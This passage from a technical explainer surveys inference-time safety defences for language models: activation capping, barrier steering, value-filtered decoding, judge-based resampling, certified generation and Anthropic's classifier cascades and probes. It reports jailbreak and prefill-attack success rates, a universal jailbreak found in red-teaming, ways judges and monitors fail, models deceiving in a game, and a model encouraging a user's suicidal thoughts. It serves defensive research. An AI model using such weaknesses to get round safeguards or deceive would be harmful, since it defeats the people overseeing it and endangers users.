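They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The projection stayed high in conversations about coding and, for the most part, writing. It fell when users talked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. The user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next answer's projection, so "drift" may be a misleading name if it suggests a slow process inside the model. The message predicted only about 10% of the variation in how far the projection moved from the previous answer. A practical request, such as asking for a checklist, could raise the projection again.

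A low projection makes harmful answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. When Lu and colleagues had a model adopt a character and then asked it a harmful question, the projection had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Activation capping applies the cap formula along this axis. The threshold was the 25th percentile of projections from a large sample of ordinary and role-playing answers, which was close to the model's average projection when it acted as itself. Capping one layer had too little effect, so the best settings capped eight neighboring layers out of 64 in Qwen3 32B and sixteen out of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

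The main test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. This is a better tradeoff than most vectors in the previous section achieved, but a 60% cut from those rates would still leave harmful answers to between 26% and 35% of the prompts. Lu and colleagues used these same tests to pick the best of many settings, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

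For long conversations, the evidence consists of individual cases. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama and withdrew from other people, and the model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, the model recognized the distress and suggested contact with others. In another case, Qwen with capping stopped reinforcing a user's belief that they had awakened a conscious machine. A limit on drift should prevent failures like these. But a replay is an imperfect test because the user's later messages respond to answers that the capped model never gave, and there are too few cases to estimate a failure rate.

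### BarrierSteer: a region with a curved boundary

A threshold on one direction divides all possible activations with a flat boundary. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, a method that learns a curved boundary. It uses a barrier function, a tool from control theory for keeping machines such as robots within safe limits. A barrier function B(h) is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside.

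To learn the region, Tran and colleagues collected model answers to harmful requests under nine kinds of attack. A classifier labeled each complete answer safe or unsafe, and every token in the answer received that answer's label. This gave about 2.75 million labeled activations for each model, all from layer 20. Four small neural networks learned to separate safe activations from unsafe ones. The method combines their outputs into a single value, B, that is never higher than the lowest output, so a positive B means all four networks classify the activation as safe.

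As the model writes, the software treats its activations as a moving point. When a new activation falls outside the region, the software takes the movement from the previous token's activation to this one and finds the smallest change to it that satisfies

∇B(h)·u + α × B(h) ≥ 0

Here u is the corrected movement, ∇B(h) is the direction in which B rises fastest, and their product is the rate at which B rises along u. If B is −2 and α is 0.01, the movement must raise B at a rate of at least 0.02. The further the activation is outside the learned range, the faster it has to return. A direct formula gives u, so each correction takes 2.4 milliseconds in a small Qwen model, compared with 191 milliseconds for an older method that searches for u.

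The table shows how often attacks succeeded, and how often the models refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous, before and after BarrierSteer.

| Model | Nine known attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% |
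| Qwen2, 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% |

The test used new harmful requests but the same nine kinds of attack as training. The adaptive attack, which was not used in training, searches for prompts that defeat the model while the defense is running. It still succeeded against Gemma about half the time, though results varied widely between runs.

Scores on MMLU and grade-school math barely changed for most models, but Qwen's math score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. It fell by almost the same amount with three other steering methods and with a correction one-tenth as strong, so the cause may be the test software rather than the barrier. The harm from stronger steering is clearer. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 reduced the adaptive attack's success on Qwen from 25% to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of the harmless prompts, and its MMLU score fell from 56% to 38%.

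### From safe activations to safe text

Tran and colleagues state that BarrierSteer gives no worst-case guarantee, but talk of a "guarantee" can still lead readers to infer that the text will be acceptable. That inference assumes that the software can keep the activation in the safe region, that the region was learned correctly, and that activations in it produce acceptable text. Some of these assumptions are much better supported than others.

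Only the premise about keeping the activation in the region has been proved. For capping, the proof is simple algebra. If an activation's projection ρ is below the threshold m, adding (m − ρ) × v to the activation raises the projection to exactly m, so every token's projection is at least m after a capped layer.

The theorem for BarrierSteer is weaker, showing only that a correction shrinks the violation (how far B is below zero) to at most e^(−α) times its former size. That is 99% at α = 0.01, the setting used in the main tests. Even if the gains carried over from token to token, halving a violation could take 69 tokens. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the activation may therefore still be outside the region after a correction. The proof also assumes that activations follow a smooth path over each step, although successive activations belong to different tokens. Tran and colleagues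 consider this assumption reasonable for a single step but do not prove it. The theorem is much too weak to explain the low attack rates, which are an experimental finding.

The premise that the region is correct is unproven, and the measurements are mixed. If the other premises held, a perfect region would have stopped the adaptive attack as well as the known ones. The labels are also crude, because a harmless opening sentence counts as unsafe if the answer later turns harmful. In Llama, ordinary text fell on the wrong side of the honesty threshold.

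Capping has another weakness in languages other than English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the Spanish one but only 0.38 with the Swahili one. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state fell below the threshold learned from English, so capping would alter normal answers, most of all in the languages with the least text online. The English axis transferred better than the threshold. In nine languages, strong steering toward the Assistant reduced harmful answers about as much with the English axis as with the language's own. Swahili speakers would therefore probably keep much of the protection but get more of the side effects.

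The remaining premise, that activations in the region produce acceptable text, does not always hold. Like any steering, these corrections cannot bring a token's probability to zero, so ordinary random sampling can still produce any text. Activations in the region may rarely produce unacceptable text, but only measurement can show this. Later layers can also turn an activation that looks safe into an unsafe answer. The clearest evidence comes from activation capping, which keeps activations within its limits at every capped layer. The capped models still gave harmful answers to jailbreaks about 40% as often as before.

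If every activation stays within the permitted range while the model reads a prompt and writes the answer, a threshold method never intervenes, and the answer is the one the unsteered model would have given. Unlike with an always-on vector, an operator can count how often corrections occur in its own traffic and know that all the other answers are unaffected.

### A judge that reads every turn

A learned judge can instead read each reply before the user sees it and have the model rewrite any reply that breaks the rule. Because the judge works on the text itself, this method requires no assumptions about activations, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge that scored harmful answers for Lu and colleagues agreed with a person on 91.6% of 200 samples. That is good enough for research, but it means the two disagreed on about one answer in 12.

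Using a second model as a judge also takes more compute and time, because it has to read every turn while the user waits, and each failed answer means generating another. To catch a gradual change, the judge has to read the whole conversation, not just the latest reply. For example, "I will always be here for you" may be kind in the second turn but harmful in the twelfth, if the user has stopped talking to friends by then.

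Honesty is harder to judge than tone because the judge may lack the facts. In their tests, Herbster and colleagues gave the judge a statement of what the model had done wrong. A deployed judge could get this information from the system prompt or activity logs, but it could not detect a plausible lie about something nobody recorded. Steering does not require access to the facts. In a version of the game Among Us, in which two players secretly work against the rest, steering those two toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with mirroring.

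Herbster and colleagues also trained Llama on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Steering with the same honesty direction reduced the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% with the target method and to 20.8% with mirroring. The direction helped even though they had learned it before this training changed the model's weights, but more than a fifth of the answers were still misaligned.

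None of these three studies compared steering with a judge that triggers rewrites, so nobody can yet say which prevents more violations for the same cost. An operator can use both. A model that lied because of its instructions or the course of the conversation may well lie again when asked to rewrite, and steering the second attempt could make an honest answer more likely. Lu and colleagues also suggest using the projection to monitor a model in real time. An operator could then save money by calling the judge only when the projection drops, but would miss any bad answer the model gave while the projection was normal.

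## Scoring and resampling text to avoid harmful answers

A learned judge that scores finished replies can reject a harmful one only after the model has written it. Guided decoding uses a learned score earlier, while the model is still generating the reply. Both methods suit rules that no program can check exactly, and both are affected by errors in the model that supplies the score. Even a low error rate adds up over repeated retries, because each one is another chance for the judge to accept a harmful reply.

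### Predicting how an answer will end

Guided decoding usually relies on a value function, V. It estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model continues as usual from the text so far. This is the counterpart of h, the chance of a valid ending that would correct a token mask, with a judge's verdict in place of a parser's. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, give the common way to use it. The software multiplies each token's probability p by a factor that grows with V, then rescales:

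new probability ∝ p × e^(λV)

Here λ sets the strength, and at λ = 0 nothing changes.

One of their test prompts was a request for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. Without guidance, Mistral 7B generated a disclaimer of support for crime, then offered "advice" and discussed planning a theft. With guidance, it offered "tips" and turned to jewelry appraisal. The table uses invented numbers for this choice and for a harmless question about cleaning a ring. The last column shows a simpler rule, which blocks any token with a value below 0.5.

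| Token | Probability | V | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | Blocked below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "advice" (theft) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0 |
| "tips" (theft) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.996 | 1 |
| "soap" (ring) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| "water" (ring) | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

For the theft prompt at λ = 2, the harmful continuation has weight 0.8 × e^0.4 = 1.19 and the safe one has weight 0.2 × e^1.8 = 1.21, so the harmful one still comes up about half the time. Raising λ to 10 nearly eliminates it, but also changes the answer about the ring, where both tokens were almost certainly safe. Blocking low-value tokens prevents the harmful continuation without changing the answer about the ring.

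### ARGS, controlled decoding and SafeDecoding

Earlier methods mostly reweighted token probabilities. Controlled decoding, from 2023, samples a set of candidate tokens and applies the exponential formula to them. ARGS, from 2024, adds the weighted score to the probability (p + w × V) and always picks the candidate with the highest total.

SafeDecoding, also from 2024, has no value function. Its developers fine-tune a second copy of the model to be safer. For the first few tokens of an answer, the software then replaces p with

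p + α × (p′ − p)

where p′ is the safer copy's probability. It considers only tokens that both copies rank highly. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, tested it on Llama 2 7B. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model refused rose from 20.0% to 28.4%. SafeDecoding also gave no protection against an attack in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer, which succeeded 33.9% of the time with it and 33.0% without. A likely reason is that the attack takes over the very tokens that SafeDecoding adjusts.

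### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues use the blocking rule. Their filter removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It works like a token mask that uses a learned score instead of a grammar.

A small network estimates V from the model's activations, so the operator needs access to the model's internals. To train the network, Einbinder and colleagues sampled 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts and had Llama 3.1 8B label each answer safe or unsafe. In a test on one dataset, the network's scores over the first quarter of an answer identified about 70% of the answers that turned out unsafe, roughly the same share as its scores over the last quarter. Harmful answers can therefore often be recognized early enough to redirect them.

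During generation, the software draws a token from the model and keeps it if its score is at least a threshold c. Otherwise it draws again, up to 39 more times, and keeps the first token that passes. If none passes, it uses the one with the highest score. The filter is a soft limit because the score can be wrong and because the software sometimes accepts a token that fails.

What sets the method apart is a bound on how often it alters an answer that was already safe. Suppose the model would write 1,000 answers to a prompt, 900 of them safe and 100 unsafe, and the value function is exact. Take c = 0.2 and look at the answers whose value drops below 0.2 at some point. Fewer than 20% of these can end up safe, because that is what a value below 0.2 means. So for every four unsafe answers in this group there is at most one safe one. The group contains at most 100 unsafe answers, and therefore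 at most 25 safe ones, which is 2.8% of the 900. In general,

share of safe answers altered ≤ c/(1 − c) × (unsafe answers / safe answers)

and for a mixture of prompts the last ratio becomes an average. Raising c to 0.5 raises the bound in this example to 11.1%.

A learned value function is not exact, so the bound may fail in practice, and Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold by calibration instead. They take fresh answers that the judge called safe, record the lowest value each one reached, and choose the highest threshold c that would have altered no more than a chosen share α of them, with a small correction for sample size. A new safe answer then has at most probability α of being altered, as long as new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. This holds even if the value function is poor, because calibration then gives a lower threshold, which blocks less.

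An operator thus controls the filter with one number, which limits unnecessary changes but not harm. Einbinder and colleagues also prove that filtering never makes answers less safe on average if the value function is exact. Their examples include failures. In one, the unfiltered model declined a request about making a firebomb and suggested safe alternatives, while the filtered model began to describe the device.

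### Safety, helpfulness and speed

The table shows results with up to 40 candidates per token on prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset for training assistants. Without the filter, 84% of answers were safe.

| Safe answers the filter may alter (α) | Safe | Helpful | Unchanged by the filter | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
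| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

At α = 5%, where the guarantee that safe answers will be left alone is strongest, the filter did not make the model safer. At α = 45%, it cut unsafe answers from 16% to 6.5%, but it altered more than half of all answers, most of which must have been safe already. Results on the BeaverTails dataset were similar, with safety rising from 86% to 90.0% at α = 45% and 95.0% at α = 85%. The guarantee is real, but an operator who wants a large gain in safety has to give up most of it.

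Altering an answer doesn't necessarily make it worse. The helpfulness scores fell by 8 points over the whole range, and each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. Complying with a harmful request also counts as helpful, so part of the decline is what the operator wants.

The filter's clearest advantage is that it leaves some answers unchanged, whereas controlled decoding, ARGS and a third method, CARDS, changed every one. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as they did and ran at a similar speed, though slightly slower at the strictest settings. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, 93.5% of filtered answers were safe, compared with 79.5% under controlled decoding, but this gap overstates the filter's advantage because the filter was at its strictest setting and controlled decoding at its mildest. Einbinder and colleagues used that test mainly to examine robustness. When they added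 random errors to the value estimates, the filter usually stayed ahead.

All the safety figures come from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge that also labeled the training data. A value function trained on a judge's labels also learns that judge's mistakes, and evaluating with the same judge will not reveal them. In a check on 280 examples, the judge's labels matched the researchers' 91.4% of the time.

### Retrying until the judge accepts

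Rejection sampling does not need a value function or access to the model's internals. A learned judge can replace the exact checker, and the result then depends on three rates.

Let p be the share of the model's answers that break the rule, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly rejects. Take 10,000 answers with p = 5%, s = 95% and f = 2%. Of the 500 violations, the judge misses 25. Of the 9,500 acceptable answers, it accepts 9,310. The operator therefore accepts 9,335 answers, of which 25 break the rule, or 0.27%. In symbols,

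violation rate = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The denominator is the chance that the judge accepts any one answer. The average number of tries is one divided by that chance, here 1.07. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same formula, with f = 0, for math solutions that a fallible checker has accepted.

For ordinary traffic this is a good tradeoff, because violations fall by a factor of almost 19 while the model generates 7% more text, plus the computation needed to run the judge. But the result depends heavily on p, which the operator does not control. The table keeps the same judge and varies only the model's tendency to break the rule. The last column shows the results if the operator allows one try and displays a fixed refusal when the judge rejects it.

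| Answers that break the rule (p) | Violations after unlimited tries | Average tries | Violations with one try, then refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 1.03 | 0.05% |
| 5% | 0.27% | 1.07 | 0.25% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 1.9 | 2.5% |
| 90% | 31% | 7.0 | 4.5% |
| 99% | 83% | 16.9 | 5.0% |

The bottom row describes a successful jailbreak, a prompt on which the model almost always complies. Good answers to such prompts are so rare that most of the answers the judge accepts are violations it missed. With unlimited retries, a system whose judge catches 95% of violations still delivers a violation 83% of the time on such prompts.

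Giving up early avoids this, but with p = 5%, stopping after one try would leave 6.7% of requests unanswered, including some that deserved an answer. A second try reduces that to 0.4%, but raises the violation rate in the bottom row from 5.0% to 9.6%. A company should probably accept the extra refusals for a rule about weapons, but can allow a few more tries for a rule about tone.

### When the judge's errors depend on the prompt

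The formula assumes that the judge's error rates and p are the same for every prompt. Neither assumption is realistic. Angell and colleagues found that violations cluster around particular requests, and clustering can eliminate the benefit of retrying. Suppose p is 5% overall because the model always breaks the rule on one prompt in 20 and never on the others. The formula still gives 0.27%, but the true rate is 5%, the same as with no judge, because unlimited retries on the bad prompts must end with a violation that the judge missed. Refusing as soon as the judge rejects an answer would give 0.25%.

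Evidence of this pattern comes from code generation. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied model-written programs checked by tests that faulty programs sometimes passed. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard tasks, on which false passes were more common. When false passes were penalized, further attempts soon brought smaller gains and then losses. Although harmful text is a different subject, the same mechanism can operate wherever the check is fallible and prompts vary in difficulty.

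The judge's errors probably cluster too. An unusual language or fictional framing that gets a harmful answer out of the model may also make that answer look harmless to the judge, which would put s far below its average on the prompts where it matters most. Running the same judge twice does not help much. If its errors were independent, two checks would miss only 0.25% of violations instead of 5%, but a second check of the same text tends to repeat the first mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) includes this correlation between repeated calls in its model of how to divide computing time between writing answers and checking them. Adding a different kind of judge should help more than running the same one again.

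Best-of-N sampling is similar to retrying. The model writes a fixed number of answers, N, and the software returns the one with the best score. If all N are harmful, it returns a harmful one, so a safety rule still needs a minimum score and a refusal to return when no answer reaches it. A larger N also gives the judge more chances to miss a harmful answer. If every answer to a prompt is harmful and the judge independently misses each one 5% of the time, the chance that it misses at least one is 40% for 10 answers and more than 99% for 100.

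### What C-SafeGen certifies

Because the outcome depends on error rates that vary with the traffic, an operator might want a proven upper limit on the risk. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) provides one, along with a new way of generating text.

The generator writes one "claim", roughly a sentence, at a time. After each claim, a guard model, which is a classifier trained to recognize unsafe text, scores the answer so far. If the score is bad, the software deletes the latest claim and has the model write another. If the model gets stuck, the software adds small random changes to its stored activations to push it toward different text. An application that displays text as it arrives would have to hold back only one claim at a time.

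The certificate is a separate statistical step, and it works for any way of generating answers. The operator runs the system on a set of calibration prompts and has the guard give each answer a risk score between 0 and 1. Standard inequalities then turn the average score into an upper limit that is correct with a chosen confidence. One of the two inequalities that Kang and colleagues use defines the limit r by

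R × log(R/r) + (1 − R) × log((1 − R)/(1 − r)) = log(1/δ)/N

where R is the average score, N the number of prompts and δ the accepted chance of error. They compute a second limit from the binomial distribution and keep the lower of the two. With an average score of 2% on 500 prompts and 95% confidence, the certified limit is just under 4%.

This limit applies to the average risk score this guard gives to answers on prompts drawn from the same source as the calibration set. The inequalities in the proof apply to that average, although Kang and colleagues word their theorem as if it covered the risk of an individual answer. An average of 4% could come from 96 harmless answers and four with the maximum risk score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) cites recent work on how controlling only the expected harm can miss rare but severe failures.

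The certificate's dependence on the guard is a bigger limitation. A harmful answer that the guard mistakes for a safe one adds almost nothing to the average. A guard that scored every answer 0 would give any model a certified risk of at most 0.6% on 500 prompts. A certificate therefore means little unless the guard has been separately tested against human judgments. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say that new kinds of attack may break the certificate.

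In tests on two sets of harmful requests, the generator had the lowest risk of the six methods compared, and the measured risks stayed below the certified limits. The ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same guard decided which claims to delete and scored the results.

Contrary to a further theorem, deleting and rewriting claims does not always preserve the model's relative preferences among acceptable answers. The method has the same flaw as a token mask. It deletes an unsafe continuation but keeps the claims before it, so openings that often lead to unsafe text come up more often than they should.

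### The cost of search

Writing many answers and discarding most of them is slow. Kang and colleagues measured more than 40 seconds per request when a model wrote ten answers and kept the best, and about 7 seconds for their generator, which rewrites only the claims its guard rejects. Storing the guard's computations for claims it had already accepted cut the generator's time to below 5 seconds.

Some methods aim to save more computation by judging partial answers and pursuing only the promising ones. Beam search keeps several partial answers at each step, and Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations before choosing one. Both work well for reasoning problems, but *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that they did worse than the simpler best-of-N at preventing harmful answers with the same amount of computation. The tests used Llama 3 8B and the attack in which someone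 else supplies the start of the model's answer. At around 90 trillion arithmetic operations per request, the attack succeeded about half the time against best-of-N, 70% of the time against beam search and 80% against tree search.

Search takes a lot of computation because it calls the judge model for every candidate token it considers, whereas best-of-N calls it once per finished answer. Even a judge with only 1 billion parameters soon accounts for most of the computation. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the number of continuations that beam search explored, the attack's success rate fell from 78% to 56%, but computation rose from 122 to 320 trillion operations.

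Their remedy is a judge that scores every possible next token in a single call. They trained it to imitate the ordinary judge, using 4 million scores for partial texts. The search excludes tokens that never appeared in this training data, because their scores would be meaningless. It also stores the computation for shared openings so that it doesn't have to repeat it for each partial answer. The table shows the attack's success rate on two sets of harmful requests when all the defenses use the same amount of computation.

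| Defense | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron-1 needed about 60 trillion operations to reduce the attack's success rate to about 40%, while best-of-N needed about 190 trillion. Saffron-1's protection was still weak, since the attack succeeded 33.6% of the time even with 64 partial answers side by side. The answers were also at most 32 tokens long, too short to show whether a search that avoids harm at the start of an answer also avoids it later.

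### A small safe model as a drafter

A safety method can also make a model faster. Speculative sampling, a common way to speed up a large model, uses a small model to draft several tokens. The large model checks them all at once, and the software keeps those that pass. Wang and colleagues use a drafter trained to return to a refusal even after an answer has started badly.

The drafter also helps detect jailbreaks. On harmless requests the two models mostly agree. On a jailbreak, the large model tends to comply and the small one to refuse, so the share of accepted drafts falls. The software recalculates this share every few tokens. While the share is high, the software chooses mainly among tokens that both models rank highly and otherwise follows the large model. When it falls, the software considers the top tokens of either model and gives the small one more weight, which makes a refusal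 possible.

With the defense, the supplied-opening attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded 3.6% to 9.7% of the time, depending on the length of the opening, compared with 33% to 35% without it. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%. The time per token fell by 11%, and by 29% on the 13-billion-parameter version. The larger model's score on grade-school math problems fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, presumably because the drafter, with 1.1 billion parameters, is bad at math. These are old models, though Wang and colleagues report similar results on Llama 3. The method also requires a small model with the same vocabulary as the large one.

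### Keeping the refusals a model already makes

An operator's own settings can also make harmful answers more likely. Raising the temperature divides every logit by a larger number, which evens out the probabilities and makes the model's text more varied. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.51. If that token begins a refusal, the model refuses less often.

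Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured how sampling affects refusals in seven open models. At a temperature of 2, the models kept 91.9% of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding. A user who can ask repeatedly can get past more refusals than that figure suggests, because between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got a coherent answer at least once in ten samples.

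The proposed fix uses greedy decoding to determine whether the model refuses. The software first generates an answer greedily and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. Once the text differs from all of them, usually within a few tokens, the software discards it and samples an answer at the high temperature. If the text continues to match, the software returns the greedy refusal. This kept 98.3% of refusals and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for other requests. The share of refused prompts that got an answer within ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. At least 98.1% of the requests that the models would have answered still went to ordinary sampling, with the models' probabilities unchanged.

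Unlike the filters and guards, this method needs no judge while it runs, because it uses the model's own greedy answer to determine whether to refuse. It therefore gives no protection on a prompt that the model would answer under greedy decoding, and it preserves mistaken refusals along with justified ones.

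## Blocking weapons-related answers in a deployed assistant

Jailbreaks can get a model to give weapons instructions it would normally refuse, so a company that sells access to a capable model needs a safeguard that does not rely on the model's own refusals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has published two designs, with figures for missed attacks, refusals and compute use. Anthropic produced these figures and has an interest in their looking good, though outside groups, including the British and American governments' AI institutes, also tried to break versions of the system.

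### Turning written rules into classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first design, which starts with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow and block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic uses Claude to generate many example prompts and answers for every category on the list. It then translates examples into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognize forbidden content however a user words the request. The training data also includes harmless requests from a contractor, to reduce false alarms. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can revise the list and generate new training data.

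One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Users don't have to wait for a check of the finished answer, but they may see the beginning of an answer before the classifier blocks it.

Anthropic tested the system with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the prompts' success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

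A 4.4% success rate is still high for an attacker who can keep trying, so Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most or all of a set of forbidden questions. Making a weapon takes many difficult steps, so a strategy that works for all of them is much more dangerous than one that gets a single answer.

An early prototype of the classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by 183 people to find a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic opened the improved version to the public for a week in February 2025 and invited people to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration made attacks easier because an automatic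 grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week, though it could do so in a real product.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

The first design's output classifier checked answers without the prompt, so it could miss answers that look harmless alone but are dangerous in light of the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It processes the prompt first, then checks the answer every few tokens in the context of the whole conversation. The software stores the computations for text it has already processed, so it does not repeat them at every check.

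To compare the designs, Anthropic offered rewards to red-teamers, people who test a system by trying to break it. They looked for jailbreaks that worked on eight weapons-related questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five of the eight. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

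Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. The rate per attempt fell by more than half, but the exchange classifier required 50% more computation.

### Escalating only suspicious exchanges

A classifier cascade reduces the computation needed by having a small classifier read every exchange and send only the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, about 1,000 of every 10,000 exchanges reached the larger classifier, and the system refused about four.

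Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable, because each one uses some extra computation but does not by itself cause a refusal. Misses matter more, because the larger classifier never receives an exchange that the small one lets through and so cannot correct the mistake. Cunningham and colleagues therefore made the small classifier sensitive enough to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's red-teaming.

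This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A newer large classifier and more efficient software accounted for a threefold reduction, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8. The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one but read ten times as many exchanges, so it accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute. Making this first stage more efficient would therefore save the most.

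### A probe on the model's own activations

The cheaper first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

z = w·h + b

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the activation h is (4, −1), and the probe has weights w = (0.5, −1) and bias b = −1. Then z is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the probability of harm is 0.88. The probe leaves the activation at (4, −1), so it has no effect on the next token. Steering would change the activation, while conditional steering (CAST) reads activations to determine whether to steer.

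Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads the activations of every layer. The model has already computed these to write its answer, so the probe adds very little work. For a model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that the probe needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder, because it has to give a score at every token while the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A dangerous answer may open with several harmless sentences. BarrierSteer, the method with a curved safety boundary, labeled every token in such an answer unsafe. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this in two steps. They first average the scores over 16 neighboring tokens, so that one unusual token cannot trigger an alarm. They then give each position t a weight in training that grows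 with its average score, z̄:

weight at t = e^(z̄ at t) / (sum of e^z̄ over all positions)

Suppose the average scores at three positions are −2, 0 and 3, giving them weights of 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. If the exchange is harmful, training mostly reinforces the high score at the third position and hardly penalizes the low score at the first, where nothing harmful may have appeared yet. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm and receives almost the entire penalty.

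Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public chatbot dataset. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It did better than the small classifier from the first cascade and almost as well as the large one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

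The probe is also useful alongside a separate classifier. Its scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the large classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone or averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers. This supports the earlier argument that adding a different kind of check helps more than repeating the same one.

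### One exchange through the complete system

Suppose a student asks Claude why some pesticides are poisonous to people. As Claude writes its answer, the probe keeps a running average of its scores. If the average stays below the threshold, as it does for about 94.5% of traffic, no further check takes place. If it rises above the threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and combines the two scores:

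final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. This is below a blocking threshold of, say, 0, so the answer continues. If the classifier had given 1, the final score would be 1.55 and the software would stop the answer. It doesn't ask the model to try again, so retries don't give an attacker extra chances to get a harmful answer past an imperfect check.

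The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

| System | Computation (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

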